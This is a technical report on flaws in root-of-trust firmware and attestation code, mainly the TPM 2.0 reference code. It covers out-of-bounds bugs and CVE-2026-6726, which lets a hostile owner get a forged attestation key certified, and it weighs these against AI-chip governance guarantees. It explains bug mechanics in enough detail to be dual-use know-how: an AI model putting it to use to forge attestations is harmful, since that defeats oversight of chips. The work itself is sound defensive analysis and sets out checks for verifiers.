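# Implementation vulnerabilities in root-of-trust firmware and attestation protocol code

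## How a chip proves what it is, and where its code can fail

A root of trust is the hardware and firmware that everything else on a device depends on to work correctly. In a modern chip it is usually a small processor with some read-only code and a secret that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. It starts the device from manufacturer-approved firmware and produces attestations, which are signed statements about the device's identity and the software it has loaded. A remote party, the verifier, checks an attestation and decides whether to accept it. Cloud companies use attestation to show customers what a rented server is running. Proposals to govern AI chips would use it to show a regulator or manufacturer which chip produced the attestation and what firmware that chip runs.

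*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) is the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of remote attestation. It reserves the term "roots of trust" for components that produce no evidence about themselves, so someone else, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for them. That makes a bug in a root of trust worse than the same bug in an ordinary driver, because no lower layer could report it.

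An AI accelerator in a data-centre server may have to prove its identity and firmware to a remote verifier. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the public specification of an open-source root of trust for such chips, sets out each step of this process. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator goes through a similar sequence, but its firmware is mostly closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced that sequence together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by instrumenting NVIDIA's drivers and reading its patents.

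### From power-on to a signed reply

Caliptra's microcontroller is one of the first parts of the chip to start. It runs code from ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. The ROM code loads two pieces of replaceable firmware: a short first stage and then the runtime firmware, which provides services to the rest of the chip.

Before running either piece, the ROM code checks who signed it. The firmware comes with its public keys, so the ROM code first checks that they are the right ones. It hashes the vendor's keys and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses, which are bits that can change only once. It does the same for the owner's key if the fuses hold a hash of it, and it checks that no fuse marks the vendor's key as revoked. Then it verifies the vendor's and the owner's signatures and compares each piece of firmware with a digest in the signed table of contents.

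The ROM code checks the firmware's version number last. If the number is lower than a counter stored in fuses, the ROM code rejects the firmware even though its signature is valid. Without this check, an owner could reinstall an old signed release and exploit a vulnerability that the manufacturer has since fixed. A platform vendor can disable the check with another fuse, but the measurements include that fuse's state, so a verifier can detect the change.

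A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware or configuration, recorded for use in attestation. Each boot stage measures the next one before starting it. Caliptra has 32 registers for measurements, and firmware adds to a register by extending it:

new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)

The result depends on all the items and their order. Some registers describe only the current firmware, while others accumulate its history since power-on. The history lets a verifier discover that a chip ran a known-bad version between two good ones.

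The measurements also shape the keys. DICE is a scheme that derives a device's keys from a secret combined with measurements of its firmware. In Caliptra, hardware decrypts a unique device secret from the fuses at power-on, uses it and immediately erases it. The permanent identity key descends from that secret. So does a chain of further secrets, one for each layer of firmware:

first-stage secret = HMAC(device-level secret, hash of first stage and security state)

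runtime secret = first-stage secret mixed with the hash of the runtime firmware

HMAC is a hash that also takes a key. Each secret yields a signing key pair. If an attacker alters the first stage, its hash changes, so the chip derives a different key and its certificate lists the altered measurement. The first stage passes on the runtime secret but not its own, so a bug in the runtime firmware should not expose the keys of the layer below. The "security state" in the first line includes whether someone has opened the chip's debug port. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* also takes configuration as an input separate from the hash of the code.

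A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to its holder. In the factory, the vendor signs one for the chip's identity key. At boot, each layer signs one for the key of the layer above and writes that layer's measurements into it. The H100's chain has five certificates, starting with NVIDIA's root, followed by those for the model, the factory's provisioning authority, the individual device, and the device's attestation key, which signs the reports.

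None of this shows that the chip is answering now, because an owner could record a good reply and replay it after changing the firmware. The verifier therefore sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used once, and the chip signs it together with its measurements. Birkholz and colleagues point out that this establishes the time only roughly. The signature must be later than the nonce, but the measurements may be much older. They often date from boot, so they can still look good after an attacker takes over the running firmware.

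To check an H100, the verifier replaces the root certificate it received with its own copy, checks the signatures along the chain and uses NVIDIA's online service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. It then checks the signature on the report and compares up to 64 measurement records with reference values that NVIDIA has signed. If any record does not match, attestation fails. The comparison can be incomplete. The verifier software in *EnclaveX* (2026) did not fully support the measurements of NVIDIA's newer H200, so the experiment verified only the ones that the software recognised.

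### Where the TPM, DICE, SPDM and Caliptra sit

The oldest of the four is the TPM, or Trusted Platform Module, a standard security component that stores keys and signs attestations for its host computer. It can be a separate chip on the motherboard or firmware inside the main processor. Another component has to take the measurements and pass them to the TPM, as Birkholz and colleagues note. In a server, the boot firmware does this, so the verifier has to trust both the firmware and the TPM.

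A TPM's endorsement key (EK) is a long-lived key that identifies that TPM, and the manufacturer certifies it. The attestation key (AK) signs the attestations. To link the two keys, a certificate issuer encrypts a secret so that only the holder of the EK can recover it, and binds the secret to the AK's name. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds a key with that name. An issuer who gets the secret back can conclude that both keys are in the same genuine TPM, and certifies the AK. This conclusion is sound only if the TPM's code enforces the rule for releasing the secret.

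DICE is a way of writing boot code, with no chip of its own, and it suits accelerators, network cards and disks that have no room for a TPM. Caliptra is a block of circuitry and firmware that chip makers place inside a larger chip, and it uses DICE for its identity. CHIPS Alliance lists data-centre CPUs, GPUs and TPUs among Caliptra's targets. The first version covered identity and measurement. Version 2.1, which Microsoft announced in *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), is a complete security subsystem. Its firmware is written in Rust, a memory-safe language.

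In SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, one component (the requester) asks another (the responder) to prove what it is. They first agree on a protocol version, capabilities and algorithms, after which the requester can fetch certificates and send its challenge. On the H100, the responder runs on one of the GPU's own processors and the requester runs in NVIDIA's driver on the host. The two also agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt their later traffic. In a chip with Caliptra, the responder can pass the data to Caliptra for signing. Many products use existing SPDM code instead of their own. NVIDIA's Linux driver and EDK II, a widely used code base for PC and server boot firmware, both include *libspdm*, the C reference implementation from DMTF, which publishes the standard.

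A real server has several roots of trust, and a verifier has to combine their evidence. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the Intel processor's signed statement includes the GPU's attestation report, which binds the two together. On the NVIDIA Blackwell server in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Because the evidence is combined, a flaw on the processor's side can make a sound GPU report unreliable.

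### Data that an attacker can shape

Trusted code has to read outside data before it can verify that the data are genuine. This happens in five main places in the example.

- Command buffers. The operating system sends commands to the TPM, and the rest of the chip sends commands to Caliptra through a mailbox. On the H100, the driver sends the GPU's security processor a message with the memory address of a firmware image and its hashes, keys and signatures.
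- Protocol messages. An SPDM responder parses requests from whoever is on the other end of the bus. The requester parses the replies, so the checking side is exposed to a hostile device too.
- Certificates. These use X.509, a format with nested fields of variable length. Caliptra largely sidesteps it when issuing certificates by filling in fixed-length templates, which spares it a full parser. The verifier has no such luxury.
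- Firmware images. The ROM code must read sizes, key indices and keys from an image before it can check the signature on that image.
- Shared memory. The host and the accelerator exchange data through buffers that both can reach, and that the machine's administrator may be able to reach as well.

Gu and colleagues examined that last route on an H100 in its confidential-computing mode, which is supposed to protect a customer's work from the machine's administrator. They intercepted the driver's calls to the GPU and decoded 1,588 command types. The commands' contents were encrypted, but most of the metadata around them was not, including the pointers that mark the next message to read or write. A hostile host could change those pointers to repeat, reorder or drop calls, though this would not by itself forge an attestation. The researchers describe the problem as a partial threat to integrity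 and reported it to NVIDIA.

### Kinds of bug

In a memory-safety bug, a program reads or writes memory outside the object it is handling, or after that object has been freed. In a logic bug, every memory access is valid, but the program makes the wrong decision. The table gives an invented example of each class.

| Bug class | What goes wrong | Simplified example |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read | Code reads past the end of an object | A message of 20 bytes has a length field of 200, and the reply includes 180 bytes of neighbouring memory |
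| Out-of-bounds write | Code writes past the end of an object | Firmware copies a 300-byte certificate field into a 256-byte buffer and overwrites what lies behind it |
| Use after free | Code keeps using memory it has given back | A session closes, and a late message makes the firmware write to the old session's address, which now holds a key |
| Type confusion | Code treats one kind of object as another | A routine for elliptic-curve keys receives an RSA key and uses part of the number as an address |
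| Check-then-use race | Data change between the check and the use | Firmware approves a length in shared memory, the host enlarges it, and the firmware reads it again to copy data |
| Wrong state transition | Code accepts a step out of order | A device treats a session as authenticated although the signature check never happened |
| Missing authorization | Code obeys without checking the sender's rights | Any program can reset a usage counter that only the manufacturer should reset |
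| Timing leak | Running time depends on a secret | Signing is slightly faster for some secret values, and thousands of timings reveal the key |

The first four are memory-safety bugs. A race often leads to one, as when the copy in the example overruns its buffer, but it can also defeat a signature check without any invalid memory access. State and authorization errors are logic bugs. Timing leaks are neither memory-safety nor logic bugs, because the program's output is correct. What they reveal varies widely. Gu and colleagues found that large memory transfers to the H100 took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal how much data is moving but not the data or the keys.

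### The guarantees and the hostile owner

A governance guarantee is a fact about a chip that a regulator or manufacturer wants to rely on. There are six that matter here:

- Device identity: the chip that answers is one particular genuine chip.
- Firmware integrity and version: the chip runs unmodified firmware from its manufacturer, no older than the required release.
- Location: the chip is in the place, or at least the country, where it is supposed to be.
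- Usage limits or licences: the chip stops or slows down without a valid permission, or beyond a set amount of use.
- Truthful usage records: the chip's log of its own work is complete and unaltered.
- Secrecy of device keys: the private keys never leave the chip.

The rest depend on the last one, because anyone who has a chip's attestation key can sign any statement on any computer, without using the chip.

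The attacker to plan for is the hostile owner, someone who owns the chip, wants the guarantee to fail, and has physical and administrative control of the machine. The standards already consider this kind of attacker. Birkholz and colleagues include the case of a manufacturer that wants to hide an AI model from the customer who bought the device, and they note that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns. CHIPS Alliance assumes an attacker who can reach every pin, vary the voltage and temperature, and, for the most valuable secrets, control all the replaceable code on the chip. It excludes attacks that open the chip's package.

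NVIDIA's assumptions for confidential computing, as Gu and colleagues describe them, also come close. NVIDIA assumes that the host is hostile and that its administrator may install other firmware on the GPU or remove the GPU from the server. Opening the package is again out of scope, partly because it is likely to destroy the chip. It is fair to assume that a thief with one GPU won't take that risk, but less safe to assume the same of an owner with ten thousand.

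A bigger mismatch is that confidential computing protects a customer from the machine's operator, but an AI company that owns its chips is both. The customer's software runs inside an encrypted virtual machine, where it is trusted to check the GPU's attestation and has full privileges to configure the GPU. The company therefore starts with access that an outside attacker could get only by breaking into the virtual machine, and a check that runs there gives a regulator no evidence. The decision to accept the attestation has to be made on a machine that the owner does not control.

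### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Published flaws usually have a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. The number contains a year and a serial number but does not indicate severity. Some organisations assign CVE numbers for their own products, including the Caliptra project, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025).

CVSS rates the severity of a flaw on a scale from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) defines the current version, 4.0, though many records still use 3.1. The base score combines how hard a flaw is to exploit with how a successful attack affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Vulnerability Metrics*, the scoring guide for the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classes scores below 4.0 as low, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 and above as critical. If a vendor publishes a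 flaw without details, NVD assumes the worst case and scores it 10.0, so a very high score can simply reflect a lack of detail in the advisory.

Vulners' *CVE-2023-32690* describes a flaw in the requester code in libspdm. Early in an SPDM conversation, the device sends a number that the requester uses to calculate how long to wait for cryptographic operations. The code stored that number without checking it and later used it to set the timeout. Version 2.3.3 fixes the flaw. Its CVSS 3.1 score is 7.5 (high) because an attacker can exploit it over a network, with little difficulty and no privileges, and seriously reduce availability, though confidentiality and integrity are not affected.

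A hostile owner gains little from this flaw. Someone who does not want a chip to answer can unplug it.

Now suppose a different flaw lets an attacker falsify a measurement, but only with physical access to the machine and administrator rights. The loss of integrity is serious, yet with everything else as before, the 3.1 formula gives the flaw a low score of 3.9. The same flaw would score 7.5 if anyone on the network could exploit it without privileges. FIRST scores physical attacks lower because fewer people can touch a device than can reach it over a network. That reasoning makes sense for a company deciding which of its thousand servers to patch first, but not when the one person who can touch the device is the attacker and already has the administrator's password. For firmware integrity, the flaw that scores 3.9 is a much more serious concern than the one that scores 7.5.

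CVSS's environmental metrics let users adjust a score to their own circumstances, and a regulator could use them to treat physical access and administrator rights as given. But NVD supplies only base scores, and warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Anyone who wants scores that assume a hostile owner has to calculate them separately for each flaw.

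## Out-of-bounds memory errors in the TPM 2.0 reference code

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the TPM standard, publishes a working implementation in C as Part 4 of the specification. Many vendors copy this reference code into their chips, firmware and cloud software. Ducklin, in *Serious Security*, put Microsoft's public copy at about 100,000 lines in nearly 500 files, not counting the cryptographic library it needs.

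Three published memory-safety bugs, CVE-2023-1017, CVE-2023-1018 and CVE-2025-2884, are in one source file, CryptUtil.c. To exploit any of them, an attacker must be able to send commands to the TPM. A hostile owner of the machine can always do this, and an ordinary program running on it often can.

### The layout of a command

A TPM command is a string of bytes with up to five parts, always in the same order. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines them as follows.

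| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | A tag, the total size of the command, and a code for the operation |
| Handles | Up to three numbers that point to keys or other objects inside the TPM |
| Authorization size | The length of the authorization area, as a four-byte number |
| Authorization area | One to three passwords or sessions |
| Parameters | The inputs to the operation, if it has any |

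The tag indicates whether the authorization size and the authorization area are present. A session is a context that the caller opens with the TPM beforehand. It can prove that the caller may use a certain key and can also supply a key for encrypting data sent to the TPM.

That encryption protects secrets that some commands carry, such as the password for a new key. If the TPM is a separate chip, these bytes travel over wires on the motherboard, where someone with a probe could read them. The standard therefore lets the caller encrypt only the first parameter of a command. That parameter must begin with a size field, which stays unencrypted. The permitted encryption methods add no padding, so the encrypted data are as long as the original. A command with several secret values packs them into one parameter.

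The TPM reads the size field to determine how many bytes to decrypt, and the sender of the command chooses the field's value. In the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3*, decryption comes before "unmarshaling", the step that turns raw bytes into typed values and checks that enough bytes are left for each one. The decryption code therefore has to check the data itself.

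### The length check in CryptParameterDecryption

The security company Quarkslab traced a command through the reference code and found both 2023 flaws in the function that decrypts the command's first parameter.

The path begins in a function called ExecuteCommand. It reads the authorization size and checks that the number is at least 9, the size of the smallest possible session, and no larger than what remains of the command. The bytes after the authorization area are the parameter area, and ExecuteCommand finds its size by subtraction. The answer can be zero, since some commands have no parameters. Another function, ParseSessionBuffer, then checks the caller's authorization. If a session asks for decryption and the command supports it, ParseSessionBuffer passes the start and size of the parameter area to CryptParameterDecryption, which in outline did this:

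```
length = first two bytes of the parameter area
data   = parameter area from the third byte onwards
if length > size of the parameter area: stop with an error
decrypt "length" bytes of data in place
```

CVE-2023-1018 occurs because CryptParameterDecryption reads the two-byte length without checking that the parameter area contains it. If the area is empty, the function reads two bytes from whatever memory follows the command. No earlier check prevents this, because ExecuteCommand checks only the authorization area. The reference code already contained a routine that reads a two-byte number safely, but the function used a macro without a bounds check instead.

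NVD's *CVE-2023-1018 Detail* (2023) describes the consequence as access to sensitive data stored in the TPM, but judging by the code, the leak appears much smaller. The function uses the two out-of-bounds bytes only as a length, and it rejects any length larger than the parameter area, whose size here is zero. The caller therefore gets an error unless both bytes are zero, and learns little more than whether they were. The contents of the bytes also vary by product. Quarkslab found that VMware's virtual TPM did not clear its buffer between commands, so the read picked up part of the previous command. Microsoft's Hyper-V filled the unused space with zeros, so the read revealed nothing.

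CVE-2023-1017 is the more serious of the two and affects commands that do have a parameter. The function compares the claimed length with the size of the whole parameter area, although it has already read two bytes of that area to get the length. If the area is 100 bytes long, only 98 bytes remain after the size field, so the largest valid length is 98.

| Claimed length | Result of the check | Bytes written past the end |
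|---|---|---|
| 98 | Accepted | 0 |
| 99 | Accepted | 1 |
| 100 | Accepted | 2 |
| 101 | Rejected | 0 |

A claimed length of 100 passes the check because 100 is not greater than 100. The function then decrypts 100 bytes starting at the third byte of the 100-byte area, so the last two bytes lie outside it. Because the function decrypts in place, it overwrites those two bytes, which do not belong to the command. The attacker can choose the new values, according to the Trusted Computing Group advisory quoted in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 flaws could impact billions of devices* (Paganini, 2023).

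Berger's (2023) *tpm2*, a patch for the open-source library libtpms, fixes the error by adding six lines. The new code checks that the size field exists before reading it, then subtracts the field's length from the size of the area. In the example, the function now compares the claimed length with 98.

Ducklin traces both flaws to redundant information. The function received the size of the area from its caller and a second size from the message, and it did not properly reconcile the two. The matching function for encrypting replies did not receive the size of its buffer at all, so the libtpms developers had to change its inputs and all the code that called it. Another out-of-bounds read was in TPM2_PolicyAuthorize, a command for authorization rules. Ubuntu fixed it in the same update as the other two, but Zaiden (2023), in *Comment 3 for bug 2009608*, recorded that it has no CVE number.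 Counting the flaws in this code by CVE number therefore gives too low a total.

### What two bytes can reach

Quarkslab confirmed the flaws in three virtual TPMs, programs that imitate the chip for a virtual machine. These were the ones in Microsoft's Hyper-V on Windows 10 and VMware Workstation, and libtpms with its companion SWTPM, which QEMU and VirtualBox use. All three contained the same faulty function but stored incoming commands differently.

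The reference code leaves the allocation of the command buffer to the vendor, so the same bug can be harmful in one product and harmless in another. VMware allocated 65,536 bytes. The longest normal command is 4,096 bytes, so two extra bytes after it fall into unused space. Hyper-V used a fixed buffer of exactly 4,096 bytes, and the extra bytes could overwrite whatever variable the compiler had placed next. SWTPM requested 4,104 bytes from the heap, the pool of memory that a program divides up as it runs, where the data next to the buffer can differ from run to run.

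Microsoft rated the impact on the TPM code in its Azure servers as low. Its engineers had not found a "consistent and easily achievable" way to gain privileges or run code with a two-byte overwrite. Google's Chrome team concluded that the bugs were not exploitable in its code, but paid Quarkslab a $20,000 reward. Quarkslab countered that small overwrites can be exploitable, because two of its researchers had earlier achieved code execution on Google's Titan M security chip by writing a single byte out of bounds.

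The Titan M case shows that a small overwrite can be exploitable, but not that the TPM 2.0 overwrite is exploitable on any particular TPM. The program that Quarkslab published only reproduces the two bugs. Microsoft could inspect the memory layout of its own products, so its assessment deserves some weight for those products but very little for anyone else's. Its standard also suits an attacker who needs a method that works on many strangers' machines, whereas a hostile owner can try thousands of times on one chip, restarting it after each failure, until one attempt works.

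There is little evidence about hardware TPMs. Quarkslab could watch the faulty code run in a virtual TPM by attaching a debugger, but a separate TPM chip has no debugging interface. The few firmware updates that the researchers obtained were encrypted, so they could not read the code and could only send commands and observe the replies. A Nuvoton chip with firmware 1.3.0.1 stopped responding after the attempted write and needed a hard restart of the computer, which confirmed that it was vulnerable. A chip that keeps working normally may have sound code, or the two bytes may have landed somewhere harmless. Quarkslab told one vendor that it was difficult to tell which without logs, a debugger or the source code.

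Nuvoton's *SA-003* reports that the out-of-bounds write fails, but that the chip detects the attempt and enters a protection mode until the power is cut and restored. Nuvoton therefore rates the flaw as a medium-severity denial of service and disputes the general score. For CVE-2023-1017, that score is 7.8 at NVD and 8.4 at SUSE, the Linux distributor. If Nuvoton is right, this bug gives a hostile owner nothing useful on this chip. Outsiders have to rely on Nuvoton's account because they cannot read the firmware.

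The worst case is an attacker's code running inside the TPM. In *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption*, CERT/CC, the US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, warns that other components of the device might not detect such code. It also advises users with high security needs to use remote attestation to detect changes to their devices. That advice is sound for changes elsewhere in the machine but does not help if the TPM itself has changed, because the TPM signs the attestation.

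Quarkslab's main worry was that a cloud customer could use the bug in a virtual TPM to break out of a virtual machine and take over the host. This matters less for chip governance, because a hostile owner usually runs the host already. The owner can then read and change an ordinary virtual TPM's memory directly, without using a bug.

### A key and a signature scheme that do not match

In 2025 an anonymous researcher reported another out-of-bounds read in CryptUtil.c, this time in CryptHmacSign, a function that signs data with an HMAC key. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Out-of-Bound Read Vulnerability* (2025) lists revisions 1.38, 1.59 and 1.83 of the reference code as affected. The two 2023 flaws affected revisions 1.16, 1.38 and 1.59, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TPM 2.0 Library Vulnerabilities May Affect Billions of IoT Devices*. So the new flaw was already in the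 file when vendors repaired the other two, and it remained in revision 1.83, released a year later. The group had said in 2023 that it was continuing its own analysis and might find more instances.

In a TPM, RSA and elliptic-curve keys have a public and a private half, while a keyed-hash key is a single secret for computing HMACs. A caller who wants a signature may specify both a key and a signature scheme, and the scheme must match the key type. According to MITRE's *Libtpms contains a possible out-of-bound access and abort due to HMAC signing* (2025), CryptHmacSign accepted a keyed-hash key with an RSA or elliptic-curve scheme. As a result, it could read up to 65,535 bytes (the largest two-byte value) past the end of the command buffer.

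The 2023 flaws are counting errors that a reviewer could find by going through one function and checking at each line how many bytes are left. In CryptHmacSign, each input is valid by itself but the combination is not, so checking the length of either input would not catch the error. The code is missing a check for the cryptographic rule that an HMAC key requires an HMAC scheme, and a reviewer has to know that rule to notice the omission. The flaw is close to type confusion, although the advisories classify it by its effect, as an out-of-bounds read. Ducklin's diagnosis of the earlier pair, that the code had two descriptions of the same thing and did not compare them, still fits this flaw fairly well.

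The consequences again differ by product. In libtpms, the program detects the bad access and aborts, so the virtual machine loses its TPM but no data leaks. MITRE accordingly lists no loss of confidentiality and scores the flaw 5.9. For the reference code, the Trusted Computing Group scores it 6.6 and rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high, but notes that the real impact depends on the vendor's implementation.

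The possible leak matters most for a governance guarantee, because 65,535 bytes could cover much of a small chip's memory. The most damaging leak would be of the endorsement primary seed, the random number from which a TPM derives its endorsement keys (EKs). With the seed, an owner could compute the chip's EK on any computer and impersonate the chip. Neither advisory reports that anyone has extracted a seed this way, and whether it is possible depends on where a given chip keeps the seed while it handles commands.

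If a seed did leak, a firmware update would not normally replace it. The Trusted Computing Group lists the primary seeds among the data that an update should preserve, so that a TPM keeps its identity. It does allow manufacturers to provide a way to change this data if a flaw might have exposed secrets. A verifier that sees fixed firmware therefore cannot conclude that the key is still secret.

### How one error reaches many products

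IBM's open-source TPM is the most literal case of copying, because its code is extracted automatically from the text of the specification. Quarkslab found both 2023 bugs in every IBM release back to at least March 2017. Google Cloud took the core of its virtual TPM from IBM's code. Microsoft's open-source version and Chromium OS also had the bugs. Quarkslab said in its announcement that the bugs could affect billions of devices, but that figure is a guess about how far the code has spread, not a count of devices with demonstrated harm. Infineon and STMicroelectronics, which both make TPM chips, replied that their products were not affected.

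The Trusted Computing Group corrects its standard by publishing errata. According to Ducklin, the errata in March 2023 described the changes to make but did not supply corrected code, so each vendor had to find and repair the faulty function in its own copy. Microsoft did so twice, once for Hyper-V and once for its public code. IBM, libtpms and Chromium OS each made their own change, and Nuvoton issued new firmware for its chip. A company that sells whole computers may depend on several of these repairs. Lenovo's *TPM 2.0 Vulnerabilities* (2023) directs customers to Nutanix, VMware or a separate notice about the Nuvoton chip, depending on what they bought. Vendors also fixed the 2025 flaw separately, and Microsoft's Windows update for it followed four months after the advisory, by the date in Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025).

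There seems to be no complete list of the copies of the reference code. When Quarkslab reported the two 2023 errors, CERT/CC first shared the report with 43 vendors, then opened it to more than 1,600 because several hardware makers wanted to reach companies above and below them in the supply chain. In 2025 Insyde, which writes boot firmware for PCs, told CERT/CC that its own code was unaffected. It said it did not know whether machines whose TPM runs as firmware in the main chipset were affected, because the chipset makers supply that code.

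Vendors' copies of the reference code also diverge over time, so a vendor's clean record on one flaw is poor evidence about the next. Infineon was not affected by the two 2023 flaws, but in 2025 it announced that CVE-2025-2884 might affect several of its TPM families and released updates for all of them. CERT/CC also lists AMD and Qualcomm as affected. The same error in libtpms has its own CVE number, CVE-2025-49133, and the list of affected vendors for it includes Red Hat, Proxmox and Gentoo. Two other vendors were safe because their products do not use CryptHmacSign. The latest flaw in the reference code, from 2026, lets an attacker forge attestations and affects every revision up to v184, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026).

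A verifier that wants to exclude vulnerable TPMs therefore needs a separate minimum firmware version for each product. For CVE-2023-1017, the minimum for Nuvoton's NPCT65x is 1.3.2.20, and for CVE-2025-2884, the minimum for Infineon's SLB 9670 is 7.86. Nuvoton notes that its fixed firmware is not certified under FIPS (the US government's standard for cryptographic modules), Common Criteria or the Trusted Computing Group's own programme, so a regulator that accepted only certified firmware would have to reject it.

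## TPM flaws that let an attacker forge attestations

The out-of-bounds errors of 2023 and 2025 corrupt or leak a TPM's memory, and what an attacker gains from them depends on the product. On 11 August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group disclosed two flaws in the reference code that let an attacker forge attestations more directly. With either one, an attacker can get a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that issues certificates, to certify an attestation key (AK) as belonging to a genuine TPM when the private key is on the attacker's own computer. The attacker can then sign any measurements they choose.

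### How a certificate authority checks an attestation key

A TPM limits what an AK can sign. Every message that the TPM generates about its own state begins with a fixed marker value. If a caller asks the TPM to hash outside data that begins with the same value, the TPM withholds the ticket required to sign that hash with the AK. The Trusted Computing Group explains that a verifier can therefore accept a signed message with the marker as the TPM's own report. Someone who holds a key outside a TPM can sign a message that contains the marker and invented measurements, so the CA has to establish that the AK is inside a TPM.

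The standard identifies each key by its Name:

Name = hash algorithm ‖ hash(public area)

The public area contains the public key and its attributes, such as whether the key may sign only the TPM's own data. Anyone who has the public area can compute the Name, so the Name alone does not show where the private key is.

To check that an attestation key (AK) belongs to a genuine TPM, the certificate authority (CA) relies on the TPM's endorsement key (EK). Most EKs can decrypt but not sign, so instead of requiring a statement about the AK signed with the EK, the CA encrypts a secret to the EK and binds it to the AK's Name. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes how the host computer then requests the secret from the TPM with the command TPM2_ActivateCredential. The TPM should release the secret only if the key with that Name is loaded.

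Linking the two keys also lets the CA revoke the AK if someone later compromises the EK, as *How To Bind A TPM's Attestation Keys With Its Endorsement Key* (2023) points out.

If the TPM already has a signing key that the CA trusts, the host can use TPM2_Certify instead. With this command, the TPM signs a statement that it holds an object with a certain Name and protects the object's private part.

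A TPM can also load external objects, for which it may have only the public key, to check other people's signatures. But anyone can load any public key, so neither command may accept an external object as proof that the private key is in the TPM.

### CVE-2026-6726: a Name left behind in reused memory

A TPM can hold only a few objects at a time, and the reference code keeps them in slots. These slots also hold hash contexts, which are unfinished hash calculations over data too long for a single command. A hash context is not a key, and the standard gives it an empty Name.

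According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library v184* (2026), when a caller removed a key, the code marked its slot as free but left the contents in place. A hash context created in that slot did not overwrite the old key's Name. TPM2_ActivateCredential and TPM2_Certify did not check whether the slot held a key or a hash context. If the removed key was an external key, both commands found its Name and behaved as if the TPM held that key.

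TPM2_ActivateCredential then releases the CA's secret, and TPM2_Certify signs a false statement. The TPM does not crash, and its output is well-formed. The CA receives a correct reply from a TPM with a genuine EK, so it issues a certificate for a key whose private half the attacker already has. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the false key can also be one used to identify a device or authenticate it on a network.

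An attacker needs one vulnerable TPM and administrator rights on its host. The attacker can then use the false AK on any computer, because they have its private key. The flaw does not limit an attacker to one false AK per TPM, so a CA that does not count the certificates it issues for each EK might certify many.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) describes the cause as a use-after-free bug and the flaw as a whole as a business-logic bug. Both descriptions are defensible. The Name is left over from an object that the TPM has released, but the commands read it from a slot that is in use again, so every access falls within a live object. In practice the flaw behaves like a logic bug, and a tool that checks only for invalid memory accesses would probably miss it.

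The fix adds one line that clears the whole slot when a caller removes an object. The commands that relied on the old Name now reject hash contexts, as do two related commands that lacked the same check.

All revisions of the reference code up to and including v184, from 2025, have the flaw. The oldest revision with a correction is 1.16, which the Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library Specification Version 2.0 Revision 1.16* (2026) dates to October 2014, so the flaw was in published code for almost twelve years. Liran Perez and Zecharye Galitzky of Intel, who found it, are also listed as contributors to the 2019 edition of the standard.

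The maintainer of libtpms, an open-source virtual TPM that contains a copy of the reference code, told CERT/CC that an earlier patch for a flaw specific to libtpms, CVE-2021-3746, had also fixed this one (CERT Coordination Center, *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage*, 2026). The reference code still had the error in 2025, so when copies diverge, the original can be left less secure than a derivative.

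On 12 August 2026, the same list showed two of its 37 vendors, AMD and Intel, as affected, four as unaffected and 31 as "unknown", including the TPM makers Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics. Vendors listed as "unknown" may still be affected. Microsoft is one of them, but exploitDog's *CVE-2026-6726* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's notice, lists updates for Windows and for PCs that use Microsoft's Pluton security processor as their TPM.

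Intel (2026) lists affected firmware for many chipsets and processors, including third- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* shows that AMD began sending fixes to computer makers in May, three months before the disclosure. Owners have to get either company's update from their computer's maker.

These notices describe the flaw inconsistently, so a reader could easily misjudge it. CERT/CC calls it information leakage, Intel escalation of privilege, and Microsoft spoofing, which is the most accurate label. AMD's summary describes an out-of-bounds read, which fits the 2025 flaw better than either of the new ones. On the same version of CVSS, Intel scores the flaw 6.8 and the Trusted Computing Group scores it 8.5. The scores differ mainly because Intel counts no loss of confidentiality.

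### Checks that a verifier can make

A CA cannot force owners to update their TPMs, but it can change the proof it accepts. The Trusted Computing Group recommends replacing TPM2_ActivateCredential with a protocol it had published ten months earlier, originally for determining a TPM's firmware version.

The verifier generates a random HMAC key, encrypts it to the EK and sends it to the host. The TPM imports the key and uses it with TPM2_Certify to authenticate a statement about the AK. The verifier also has the key, so it can check that the statement came from the TPM with that EK. Every TPM 2.0 supports HMAC keys, and the exchange needs no more network messages than the old one.

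A vulnerable TPM can still produce a false statement in this protocol, but the verifier can now recognise it. The statement contains both the object's Name and its qualified name, which also depends on where the object sits in the TPM's hierarchy of keys:

qualified name = hash(parent's qualified name ‖ Name)

A key that belongs to the TPM always has a parent, either another key or one of the TPM's built-in hierarchies, so its qualified name differs from its Name. An external key has no parent, so the two are equal. If they are equal in the statement, the object is external and the verifier should refuse to certify it. A TPM without the flaw never issues such a statement, so the check does not reject legitimate keys.

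The two digests must differ, but their hash algorithms and lengths must match, and neither value may be empty. The extra conditions presumably prevent a difference in format from being mistaken for a difference in content. The test fails for ECDAA, an anonymous signature scheme, because the TPM always leaves the qualified name empty for that scheme.

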